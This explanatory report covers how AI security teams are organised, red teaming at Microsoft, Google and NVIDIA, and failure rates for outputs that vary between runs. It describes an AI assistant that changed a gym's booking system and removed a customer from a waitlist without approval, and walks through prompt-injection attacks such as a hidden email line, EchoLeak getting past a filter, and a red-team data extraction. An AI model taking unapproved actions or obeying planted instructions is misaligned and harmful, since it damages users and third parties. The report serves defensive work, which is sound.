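# How security teams for AI systems are organised, and how outputs that vary between runs change their work

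## What a security team for an AI system does

Organisations that depend on computers employ security teams to protect them against intruders, thieves and saboteurs. Most organisations that now build or buy AI systems had a security team before they had a model. A model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most of security teams' new work now comes from large language models, which take in text and produce text, because companies connect them to email, files and other software, where their output can trigger actions.

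Security teams for AI systems face two practical problems. The first is how to organise the specialists. They can work as a single group that serves the whole company or be spread among the teams that build models and products, and someone must have final authority over whether a product with a known weakness is released. The second is that a language model may produce different outputs when given the same input twice, so a weakness may appear in one test and not in the next. Whoever has final authority must therefore base the decision on how often the weakness appears.

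An employee might ask a company assistant that runs on a language model to summarise the morning's email and deal with anything urgent. Ordinary software fetches the messages and passes their text to the model. The model outputs either a reply for the employee or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message. The software carries out any tool request and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished. A run is the whole process, from the employee's request to the last action.

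Engineers call systems of this kind agents. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, and its international partners group the risks of agents under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. In its summary of the guidance, ASD (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually, keep them to low-risk tasks and strictly limit their permissions. An assistant with free access to the company's mail and files arguably already exceeds those limits.

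### What there is to protect

A security problem needs something of value, somebody who wants to harm or take it, and a weakness that lets them. (Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, call these the asset, the adversary and the vulnerability.) For the assistant, the assets make a fairly long list:

- The model's weights are the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model turns input into output. Whoever copies the file has the model. A company that rents its model from a supplier leaves most of this worry to the supplier.
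- Training data can contain private records worth stealing. An attacker may also want to poison it, which means planting examples that change how the trained model behaves.
- Customer data sits in the mailboxes and files that the assistant reads on the job. It is at risk even if none of it ever went into training.
- Credentials are the passwords and access keys with which the assistant logs in to the mail server and the file store. A thief who gets hold of these can forget about the model altogether.
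- The assistant's actions need protection too. A message that goes out to a customer in the company's name can do damage although nobody has stolen anything.

Actions are the least familiar entry. Older software also sends messages and opens files, but a programmer decided in advance when it would. In the assistant, the model's output determines the action, and that output depends on whatever text the model has just received.

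An asset can also be damaged before it arrives. *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021) draws on 20 interviews at 15 organisations. One interviewee wondered how anyone could know that a downloaded model still had its original weights. The interviews predate today's assistants, but the concern still applies because few companies train a large model from scratch.

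### The main jobs

Protecting all this comes down to five jobs, which in a small company may well fall to one person.

Design review happens before much has been built, while the plan is still easy to change. A security engineer goes through the plan with the builders, works out who might attack the system and how (threat modelling), and proposes changes. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Willison offers a quick test for assistants. A system is in danger when it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. The company assistant has all three. A reviewer might therefore propose that it send messages only to colleagues, a limit that ordinary software can enforce whatever the model outputs. The reviewer also has to consider links, because EchoLeak,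 an attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, was designed to send data out inside a web link.

Secure infrastructure means building and running the machines, networks and login systems so that each person and program can reach only what they need. Of the team's jobs, this one changes least for AI systems. The model's weights add a large and valuable file to protect, but the methods of protection are familiar, and Shukla and colleagues stress that AI systems still need the usual authentication, cryptography and network defences.

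Red teaming is attacking one's own organisation, with permission, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. Microsoft and Google each have a team that does this to AI systems. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the term's meaning changed when the AI field borrowed it. In cybersecurity, a red team tries to get into a particular computer or network, but many people use "AI red team" to mean a group that prompts a model repeatedly until it produces something it should not. CSET also points out that red teaming measures security but does not improve it, and that a failed attack does not prove the next one will fail. Testing only the model misses problems between the model and the software around it, which is where the assistant's mail and files are.

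Small changes in a test's set-up can greatly affect its results. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), researchers planted an attacker's instruction in the output of a tool used by an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The agent followed the instruction in 12 of 20 trials when it appeared at the first step, 4 of 20 at the second and 2 of 20 at the third. A tester who had tried only the third step would have underestimated the risk.

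Vulnerability handling starts when somebody reports a weakness. The team confirms it, judges how serious it is, finds the engineers who own the faulty part and tracks the repair until it is finished. Many companies pay outsiders for such reports, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Repairing ordinary software usually means editing some faulty lines. A model has no such lines to edit, but a company can still close a particular route of attack. The security firm Aim Labs reported one such weakness, EchoLeak, to Microsoft, and Willison notes that a fix went out. The model's general tendency to act on text it reads is much harder to remove. Shukla and colleagues quote an earlier author's view that nobody can "patch" the problems behind attacks on AI at all, which is too strong given the EchoLeak fix.

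Detection and incident response involves reading logs and alerts, investigating what looks wrong, and containing the damage. The advert for a *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists incidents from outside attacks to insider threats, as well as on-call shifts. A model makes it even harder to work out why a system is misbehaving. One person interviewed by Shukla and colleagues asked how an operator should tell a system that is "just acting up" from one that is under attack. If the assistant sends a price list to an outside address, the log entry looks the same whether the employee wanted it sent, the model made a mistake, or an outsider caused it.

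All five jobs exist for any software. In the advert for Anthropic's *Application Security Engineer*, most of the duties (design reviews, threat modelling, vulnerability management, the bug bounty) would apply equally at a bank, and familiarity with AI-specific attacks appears only among the things that strong candidates "may also" have. An advert is weak evidence of what a team does all day, but official guidance also builds on ordinary security work. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from the US standards institute NIST, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and add AI considerations to it. They say the additions are needed because AI behaviour is harder to predict than that of other computer systems, its weaknesses are harder to verify and diagnose, and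 some of them are inherent in the model or its training data. The project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile* (SI for "super intelligence"), lists the draft as still under review after public comment.

### Security and safety

Many AI companies also have a safety team, which assesses and limits harmful behaviour by the model. Its work is closely related to the security team's, and people draw the line between the two in different places.

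Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intention. Safety means avoiding unintended harm, and security means withstanding deliberate attack. Their example of a message from Alice to Bob shows how a safeguard against accidents can fail against an attacker. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to see whether it matches. The checksum catches accidental errors but doesn't stop Eve, who changes the message and attaches a new checksum. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

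*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as protecting the world from the system and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. The two definitions usually classify a problem the same way, but they can differ when a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb. Critics say that such explanations are too naive to be of practical use, so they do little harm and are not much of a safety problem. Qi and colleagues reply that this is a security failure however useful the explanation is, because an attacker broke the model's refusal, which somebody meant to protect.

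GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 that involved no attacker. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list. Its user had approved neither step. From the user's side, at least, this is a safety failure on either definition. To the gym, it might look much like an intrusion, because somebody else's software had made unapproved changes to its system.

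A stranger could send the company an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to find the newest price list and send it to a given address. The employee sees an ordinary message, but the assistant's software passes all the text to the model, which may treat the hidden line as part of its task and produce a request to open the file and send it. This attack is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes it to the lack of a built-in distinction between instructions and data in a language model, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with real authority that an outsider manages to steer, as the stranger does here by using the assistant to reach a price list they can't access themselves.

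The danger is practical. The EchoLeak attack needed a single crafted email and no click from the victim. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how it got past a link filter and a classifier Microsoft used to catch such attempts.

The hidden line is clearly meant as an attack, which makes it a matter for security. But it works through the model's behaviour, without a break-in or a stolen password, and the people who can change that behaviour are those who train models, often together with a safety team. The security team can limit what the assistant has permission to do. Neither group can prevent the attack alone, and it is not clear that both together can. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, an NCSC author who goes by David C advises organisations to reduce the risk and the damage, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot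 tolerate the remaining risk.

### Where people sit, whom they report to, and who can stop a release

When a company announces that it has "embedded" security in its AI teams, it has answered one question and left two open.

A central security team serves many engineering teams, while an embedded security engineer works day to day in a single engineering, research or product team. A security champion is an ordinary engineer who takes on part-time security duties for their own team. The reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's priorities and judge their work. The power to stop a release is the authority to block or delay a launch, and the people who did the testing may not have it.

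Suppose Dana, a security engineer, works every day with the people who build the assistant. She goes to their meetings, reads their code and knows which parts they rushed. She is embedded in their team but independent of it, because she reports to the head of security, who decides her pay and next post. If she finds that the assistant leaks files, the head of product cannot mark her down for it. A central security team can lack this independence even if it works apart from the product engineers, because it may still report, two managers up, to the executive who promised the launch date.

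It is still unclear whether Dana can stop the launch. At Anthropic, the application security engineer belongs to the Security department, works closely with engineers and researchers, and must be able to "drive consensus without direct authority". According to the advert for Anthropic's *Application Security Engineering Manager*, these engineers report to a manager who is also in Security. The manager must ensure there is a process for "risk acceptance", in which someone agrees to tolerate a known weakness, but the advert does not specify who.

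### The same email, a hundred times

Suppose that Dana sends the assistant the email with the hidden line a hundred times, each time in a new session. In 98 runs the assistant ignores the line, and in 2 it sends off the price list. This is non-deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input produces different outputs or actions on different runs, largely because the software picks the model's words partly by chance. Older programs have intermittent bugs too, but a login page that accepts an empty password will normally accept it every time, so one test is enough to find the fault. If Dana had tried her email only once, she would very probably have marked it harmless. Her hundred runs give a failure rate, the share of runs in which the system breaks a security requirement, of 2 per cent for this email under these conditions. That rate does not tell her how often the assistant will fail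 against real attackers. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault which accident would trigger once in a million times may work every time for an attacker who controls what leads to it. An attacker can also reword the email until the rate climbs, or send it to everyone in the company. Dana can report the rate she measured, but whoever has the power to stop the release must decide whether it is low enough.

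## Who is responsible for AI security: what firms report and what frameworks prescribe

Dana's two failures in a hundred are useful only if someone at the company takes responsibility for them. It is hard to tell from the research who that would be. Researchers have questioned practitioners about AI security since at least 2020, but mainly about the attacks they fear and the defences they use, so responsibility tends to come up in passing. Recent polls include direct questions about responsibility, but the answers vary widely.

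### What practitioners reported from 2020 to 2022

The studies from these years are now dated. The typical system in them is a classifier, a model that sorts input into categories such as spam and not spam. Besides poisoning, the researchers asked about attacks such as evasion, in which an attacker slightly alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, and model stealing, in which an attacker queries a model enough times to build a copy from its answers.

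Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers, all from Microsoft, spoke at each one to the developer in charge of building models and to the person who secured the infrastructure. (Depending on the size of the organisation, these two sat in different teams, in the same team or in the same chair.)

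The paper does not count whom each side held responsible, but it does describe organisations relying on outside parties for security. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against manipulation. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the analysts carried this assumption over from ordinary software, where they expect a library from Google or Facebook to have been tested for security. Other organisations relied on their suppliers. One respondent, whose firm rented machine learning as a service, expected the providers to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". Sixteen of the organisations built on toolkits and ten on rented services, so nearly all had an outside party to rely on.

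Most of the organisations also lacked the means to secure their machine learning systems themselves. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not have the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, which doesn't match.) Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large organisations or government bodies. One analyst was more worried about phishing and malware, and thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". That ranking was defensible at the time, but it probably also means that nobody was responsible for this work in most of these organisations. The sample was a favourable one, since 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields, including ten in cybersecurity.

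For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. They spoke to each person for about 40 minutes and asked them to draw their machine learning project and mark where an attacker might strike. They also approached two large multinationals, but both refused after an internal risk assessment.

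Four of the 15 participants in the study by Bieringer and colleagues placed responsibility for attacks on machine learning elsewhere. One called machine learning security a "concern of the other teams", and another thought that the weak point would be the client. The researchers saw no such tendency when participants discussed passwords or networks, where they accepted the threat with little argument. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, the true share who place responsibility elsewhere could lie anywhere from about a tenth to about half. The sample was not random, since seven participants shared an employer with another participant.

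The interviews are better at showing why people leave the problem to others. Poisoned data can arrive as an ordinary user upload, but one participant, when asked about poisoning, said an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. Someone who thinks of poisoning as a break-in will reasonably leave it to whoever secures the network, and those people will see nothing wrong with the upload.

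Nine of the 15 participants believed they had something in place that would work as a defence. Some of these defences were accidental. For example, three participants kept a person in the loop for reasons unrelated to security, but this also makes an attack harder. Nobody has written down that the step protects anything, so somebody could remove the person to save money without realising that this weakens security.

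Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) followed with an anonymous questionnaire of 139 people in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. It has no result on who is responsible for security, but it does cover what participants knew. Eighty-two per cent reported knowledge of machine learning, 35 per cent of security and 29 per cent of attacks on machine learning. Fewer than a fifth reported all three, so a company that wanted one person with all this knowledge to handle security would have had few candidates.

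The researchers also asked how many of seven protective measures, such as documentation and incident response, each organisation had. Organisations that had experienced an attack, expected one or had used AI for longer had more measures. Size made no significant difference. Participants who knew about attacks on machine learning also reported more measures, but a survey of this kind cannot establish whether the knowledge came first.

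Twenty-four participants said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five of their descriptions clearly concerned an attack on machine learning. In one of the five, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Responsibility for preventing this is hard to assign, because the security team watches for intruders, the data scientists receive the labels, and the labellers work for another firm.

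Grosse and colleagues found no difference in concern between technical and non-technical staff, but that is not enough to conclude that it hardly matters whom one asks. The paper counts 48 participants as technical and 91 as non-technical, yet by its own list of job titles about 65 per cent were machine learning engineers, researchers or data scientists. Up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience.

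### What recent surveys report

In a later interview study, *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) examined why companies lack defences. According to a summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a key obstacle among the 21 people interviewed was little exposure to attacks on machine learning or to the tools for dealing with them.

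Kakkad and colleagues ran a ten-minute online survey of 12 professionals. They had recruited some of them at a conference in 2023, so part of the evidence may be older than the paper. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Asked how to enforce good practice, participants suggested hiring security experts and training machine learning engineers. One wanted AI teams to join the security team in "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work side by side. These suggestions don't establish who should be in charge of security.

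The same survey links a background in security, but not one in machine learning, to concern about attacks. However, the researchers tested six such links on 12 people, and neither of the security results would be statistically significant after the usual correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by six. If the link is real, it would be a problem for companies that leave security to their model builders. In a second study, the researchers gave 15 students puzzles about poisoning a chatbot. When asked what they had learned from earlier security contests, nine of the students named attacks on websites and one named attacks on machine learning.

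Direct evidence on ownership comes from polls. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, reports in *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) that 28 per cent of respondents place ultimate responsibility for AI with the board or executives, 18 per cent with the chief information officer or chief technology officer, and 13 per cent with the chief information security officer (CISO), who heads the security team. A fifth do not know who is responsible.

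In a survey by Acuvity AI, a company that sells AI security, the chief information officer leads AI security in 29 per cent of enterprises, Security Magazine reports. The chief data officer leads it in 17 per cent and infrastructure teams in 15 per cent. The chief information security officer (CISO) comes fourth with 14.5 per cent, although the CISO usually has the main responsibility for other areas of security.

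The two surveys report similar figures for the CISO, but they asked different questions. A board can bear ultimate responsibility while the CISO does all the work, so ISACA's poll is not evidence that companies have sidelined the CISO. Acuvity's figures do suggest this, though as a vendor it has an interest in finding the field in disorder. Together, the surveys support only the more modest conclusion that no single office accounts for even a third of the answers.

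IANS Research's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) reports that half of organisations have a dedicated AI governance committee, and describes the CISO as a bridge between legal, compliance, data and business staff. A committee can agree on a policy, but it is less clear that it can respond to an urgent incident outside working hours, such as an AI assistant sending price lists to strangers.

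Unclear ownership does the most harm when someone must decide whether to halt an AI system. In ISACA's poll, 56 per cent of respondents do not know how quickly they could halt one after a security incident. Thirty-two per cent believe they could do it within an hour, and 7 per cent think it would take longer. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* argues that a company must decide in advance who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast, and must then test the procedure. Even the 32 per cent figure deserves some caution, because it reflects what respondents believe rather than test results.

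### What still holds for language models

Much of the older evidence is out of date. In interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, a participant who worked in medicine wondered what anybody would gain from fooling the company's model. The gain is obvious when the model is an assistant that can read mail and send files. Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations which attack would hurt most, but their list did not include prompt injection. The closest attack on the list was reprogramming, in which a crafted input makes a model perform a task its owner never intended, and no organisation chose it.

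Companies' habit of relying on suppliers for security probably matters more now. A company that rents a language model cannot retrain it, so it is partly right to expect the supplier to make the model resistant to attack. But the supplier does not decide which mailboxes an assistant built on the model may open, so a customer who says "we expect them to handle it" leaves nobody responsible for those permissions.

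Academic work on attacks mostly studied a single model in isolation, but practitioners were already considering larger systems. Many of the people whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed described whole workflows, and six of the 15 mentioned several models or pipelines, which is also a fair description of an agent. One engineer in the study by Kumar and colleagues did not expect any system to be immune, but asked for something close to a failure rate: "confidence levels and expected performance".

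All of these studies rely on what people say about their own organisations, which is a bigger limitation for attacks than for most subjects. One participant told Bieringer and colleagues that poisoning was not really a concern because the company had not observed much of it. But a company would also observe little poisoning if nobody were responsible for looking for it.

### What the frameworks assign

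The surveys leave open who is responsible for AI security. A framework could specify this, but the published ones assign many security tasks to named roles and hardly any decisions.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, give a detailed division of labour with eight roles. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the routine of training, releasing and monitoring models, and their framework adds security to each step:

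- In planning, a business stakeholder, such as a product owner, sets security goals and policies, usually with help from outside experts.
- In design, a solution architect chooses the model and data sources and works out, again with outside experts, how somebody might attack the system.
- In development, data engineers protect the data, data scientists train the model to resist attacks, and software engineers write secure code around it. Some of these people double as in-house security experts, much like security champions.
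- A DevOps engineer builds security checks into the automated process that tests and releases software, and an MLOps engineer coordinates the technical staff and puts the model into production.
- A SecMLOps engineer, the only one of the eight whose whole job is security, carries out assessments and tests, monitors the system and leads the response to incidents.

In the company with the assistant, Dana would be the SecMLOps engineer. The head of product, who wants the launch, would be the business stakeholder and would write the policy that her findings have to meet. Zhang and colleagues expect the business stakeholder to have only a foundational understanding of security. They promise security from the first design onwards, but their stage-by-stage description first mentions the engineer's role at deployment, so Dana would come in late.

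The paper does not make clear how independent the testing would be. Its summary of roles gives security testing to the SecMLOps engineer. Elsewhere it requires a test of the model's resistance to attack before deployment and labels this activity DP1, but it uses the same label for building the automated pipeline, which is a job for data scientists, software engineers and the DevOps engineer. The paper could therefore mean that the SecMLOps engineer tests the builders' work, or that the builders test it themselves.

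Zhang and colleagues also want automated gates that a model must pass before release, but their role descriptions do not include setting the pass mark, choosing how many runs to make or deciding when to waive the result. The framework addresses behaviour that changes over time by having staff watch for drift, a gradual shift in the data a model receives. Drift is a different problem from a model giving two different answers to the same email on the same morning. The paper's experiments measure how defences affect the performance of its worked example, a pedestrian-detection system. They are not evidence that a company with these eight roles is safer than one without them.

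*Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021) divides responsibility by where the attack occurs. Software developers should filter manipulated inputs. Network and IT security teams should handle attacks on the network or server, because an intruder who controls the server can change the model's output directly and has little need for subtler methods. Data scientists should handle tampering with the model itself. The paper presents an argument without data, but its principle of assigning each defence to the people able to build it is sensible.

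The principle is hard to apply to the email with the hidden line. The developers should filter the line out, but EchoLeak got past such a filter, and Gupta and Dasgupta have no entry for limiting the assistant's permissions. In 2021, they could still conclude that such attacks did not require significant resources beyond standard security practice.

Besides reporting their interviews, Kumar and colleagues propose how to divide security work between developers and incident responders. Their proposal extends Microsoft's established process for secure software, which grew out of two months in 2002 when the company stopped developing new software and paired security experts with developers to fix known bugs. Developers would model threats and build in logging and monitoring. Incident responders would score weaknesses, investigate attacks and organise repairs. A diagram lists red teaming among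 the developers' needs, but the text assigns it to an independent security team. An independent team is the better choice, because people who attack their own work tend to try what they have already thought of.

*MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023) proposes a maturity model, a scale for rating how firmly an organisation has established a practice. It describes three levels for each of 19 practices. For model hardening (training a model to resist attacks), a company is at the first level if its staff do it when they can, without much structure. It reaches the second level when hardening is standard for every model, and the third when hardening is part of training by design rather than a response to an incident. Companies do not have to aim for the third level in every practice.

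The scale rates practices but doesn't specify who should own them. A company could apparently reach the third level without anyone outside the training team having looked at the model. Jedrzejewski and colleagues present the scale as an early idea that they have yet to validate with companies, so it should not be judged as a finished framework. Leaving out the owner is also reasonable where a company already has one, but assuming that it does seems risky for AI, since a fifth of ISACA's respondents could not say where responsibility lies.

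The table shows which role each document assigns to each of the main tasks. A dash means that the document does not assign the task to a particular role, and "nobody" means that none of the documents assigns it.

| Task | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and Dasgupta | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set security requirements | Business stakeholder | – | – |
| Work out likely attacks | Solution architect, outside experts | – | Developers |
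| Protect training data | Data engineer | – | – |
| Make the model resist attacks | Data scientist | Data or machine learning scientist | – |
| Filter inputs | – | System and software developers | – |
| Attack the system before release | SecMLOps engineer | – | Independent security team |
| Monitor the running system | SecMLOps and MLOps engineers | Network and IT security, for intrusions | Developers |
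| Respond to incidents | SecMLOps engineer | – | Incident responder |
| Decide which actions the model's output may trigger | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Decide how many runs a test needs | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Set the highest acceptable failure rate | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Accept a known weakness or stop the release | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

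## Central teams and how they handle requests

The published frameworks don't specify who may stop a release, but the largest companies have settled who does much of the testing. Microsoft, Google and the chip maker NVIDIA each have a dedicated AI red team that attacks systems built by many other teams. Such a group can rarely test everything the company builds, so it needs a way to decide which requests to take and how much work to put into each.

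### One request from start to finish

Suppose the company with the email assistant has a central security team, and the product team hopes to launch in two months. Microsoft has already reviewed a similar product, Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes the review.

The process starts with intake, when the product team tells the central team what it is building. At Microsoft, staff answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then picks the requirements that apply. People without security training can do this, but the software can pick the wrong requirements if their answers are wrong or incomplete. For example, if the builders of an email assistant say that it summarises email but forget to mention that it can also send email, they will get the requirements for a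 tool that only summarises.

The central team then ranks the request by risk. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the AI red team attacks the products the company designates as high-risk. Teams building other products generally do their own manual red teaming, which is reviewed in a launch readiness assessment. To rank the assistant, the central team needs to know which data it can reach, what it can do and who will use it. Knowing the underlying model is not enough, because the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patients' medical records, as *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) notes. Cowork's ability to act for its user was enough to trigger a "Sensitive Use" review, which Microsoft reserves for products that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or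 rights.

Scoping determines what the testers will try. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the damage an attacker could do and working backwards to the ways of doing it. For the assistant, the damage might be a price list sent to a stranger, and the testers would look for every route by which a stranger's text could lead to an outgoing message. The testers can also rule out some attacks. A small model may be unable to decode base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, so hiding instructions in it would probably waste the testers' time.

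Scoping requires a lot from the product team. The testers need a diagram of the system, a list of the tools the assistant can use, an engineer who will answer questions, and a test copy with invented mailboxes. Google's red teams also work with invented accounts, because their rules forbid them to touch real customer data (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026, *How Google Does It*).

For a low-risk request, the specialists may only read the design and the builders' test results, but for a high-risk one they attack the product. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions in the product's code. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. While such an attack is under way, the product team should avoid swapping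 the model or rewriting its instructions, or at least tell the testers when it does. Otherwise nobody will know whether an attack stopped working because of the change or because the output varied between runs.

The report has to explain the attack to an engineer who was not there. Microsoft's red team records the system, the person it imitated, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The company also has a "bug bar", a list of severity levels for common AI weaknesses, which should help testers grade the same fault similarly. The product team needs to name someone to receive the findings, or they will sit in a shared inbox.

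Bullwinkel and colleagues state that Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks and leaves repairs to the product teams, which have the resources to make them. Some fixes are straightforward. In one case, the testers found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common tool for handling video files, and that someone could use a specially made video to attack the company's internal network through the server. The application's engineers updated the tool and moved it to an isolated environment.

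To fix Copilot Cowork, its builders made it ask for the user's approval before any action that sends or changes content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. This exception could be a problem for the email assistant. An employee who tells it to "deal with anything urgent" has arguably approved some messages in advance, and a hidden line in an email could be worded to seem urgent.

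Finally, the testers attack the repaired system again. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) says that an organisation must track, rank and fix each finding, then check that the fix has not created a new problem. Without these steps, the paper considers red teaming "merely a performative exercise". Microsoft recommends several rounds of attack, measurement and repair. The product team has to schedule time for this, which is hard when the launch is near and the engineers believe they have fixed the fault.

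The evidence that Cowork's repairs worked is weak. The team that built Cowork also tested its resistance to prompt injection, although the AI red team had helped identify the risks. The company reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no rate or point of comparison. The company did release the product in stages, to a limited programme in late March 2026 and generally in June, so that it could find problems while fewer people were using the product.

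### Microsoft's AI red team

Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018. (CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives the year as 2019.) Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, was also first author on the 2020 interview study at 28 organisations. The team grew out of Microsoft's existing red teams and at first looked for ordinary security weaknesses and ways to make classifiers misclassify their input. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar recalls that the team's tools and procedures stopped working when it got early access to GPT-4 in 2022, and that it more or less had to start again.

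For the new work, the team added specialists in neuroscience, social psychology, linguistics and biological weapons to its security engineers, and its members now speak 17 languages between them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say specialists are needed because a language model can detect hate speech fairly well but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where only an expert can tell whether an answer is actually dangerous.

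The team chooses its targets partly by prominence. Siva Kumar lists every flagship model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, every flagship Copilot and every release of Phi, the company's family of small models. If an executive has talked about a Copilot on stage, he writes, his team probably attacked it first. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) also says that review and red teaming covered every flagship Azure OpenAI model and every Phi release. Prominence is a reasonable guide to how many people a failure would reach, but a poor one to how much damage each failure would do. The team therefore has to use its intake questions to identify obscure systems that could do serious damage, such as an internal tool with access to the payroll.

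By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In 2025 it carried out more than 100, one and a half times as many as the year before. Microsoft's wider review process handled nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but the red team almost certainly attacked only a small share of what went through review.

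Bullwinkel and colleagues draw several lessons about how to divide this work. Partner teams run standard safety tests on fixed sets of questions, so the red team can look for kinds of harm that no such test covers yet. PyRIT, a free toolkit that the red team wrote, handles repetitive work. It produces variations of an attack, sends them to the system and scores the answers. Because it can do this many times, it also helps to estimate how often a failure occurs. People still choose the targets, devise attacks that combine several weaknesses and judge the difficult answers.

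The team also found that simple attacks written by hand often work as well as mathematical methods that search for a damaging input, and sometimes better. This makes the work easier to share with product engineers, who can use PyRIT to try many of the obvious attacks on the email assistant, even if only a specialist would think of the three-step operation described above.

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that no single internal team can fully replicate the expertise, languages and regional knowledge needed to find many of the most serious failures. The company has therefore set up an alliance with 18 universities to help with testing.

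### Google's and NVIDIA's teams

Google keeps its AI Red Team separate from its traditional red team, but the two regularly attack together. Some attacks on an AI system begin with an ordinary break-in, so the traditional team might first get into an internal system and move towards the place where engineers train a model, so that the AI specialists can try to tamper with it. Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, and his co-author Rosenblatt argue that real attackers will use whichever route is easiest, regardless of a company's departments. Pete Bryan, the technical lead of Microsoft's AI red team, told CSO Online that Microsoft's AI and traditional teams are also separate but work together more and more, because agents combine the risks that each team knows.

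Google's AI Red Team gets its ideas from three other groups. Threat intelligence staff, including those at the company's security consultancy Mandiant, report what attackers are doing now. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, contributes research on attacks that may become practical later. The Trust and Safety team, which deals with abusive content, shares what it learns from its own red teaming. A tester who worked only with the email assistant's builders would probably not hear from all three groups.

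During an exercise, the testers keep a detailed log to protect themselves if somebody questions what they did and to let the defenders tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, both sides compare the log with what the defenders noticed, so the exercise tests the company's detection as well as the product. The testers then write a step-by-step account of the attack for the teams concerned. Fabian and Rosenblatt do not describe how Google chooses which products to attack or what happens when a product team disagrees with a finding.

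NVIDIA described a third arrangement in 2023. Its AI red team belongs to information security and includes both professional attackers and data scientists. NVIDIA acknowledges that a company could instead leave technical weaknesses to its existing red team, model weaknesses to researchers and harmful uses to an ethics team, but it prefers to have these skills on the same or neighbouring teams because people learn from each other. It points out that its security staff now contribute to academic papers, while its data scientists get credit for entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This is better evidence that staff learn from each other than that a mixed team finds more faults. The team still exists, and a post from October 2025, listed on NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page, draws on several years of testing many different systems.

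### The case for a central team

Scarce skills are the most obvious reason to centralise. Few people in the survey by Grosse and colleagues had all the necessary knowledge, and a company with 50 product teams will not find 50 people who do, let alone 50 who also know about biological weapons. The argument is weaker for prompt injection. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that many such attacks need no doctorate in computer science or mathematics, and that the main requirement is the habit of thinking like an attacker.

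A related advantage of central teams is shared tools. A single product team would struggle to justify writing something like PyRIT, but a central team can spread the effort over every product it tests and then give the tool to the product teams. Microsoft's product teams use the same automated tools as its experts.

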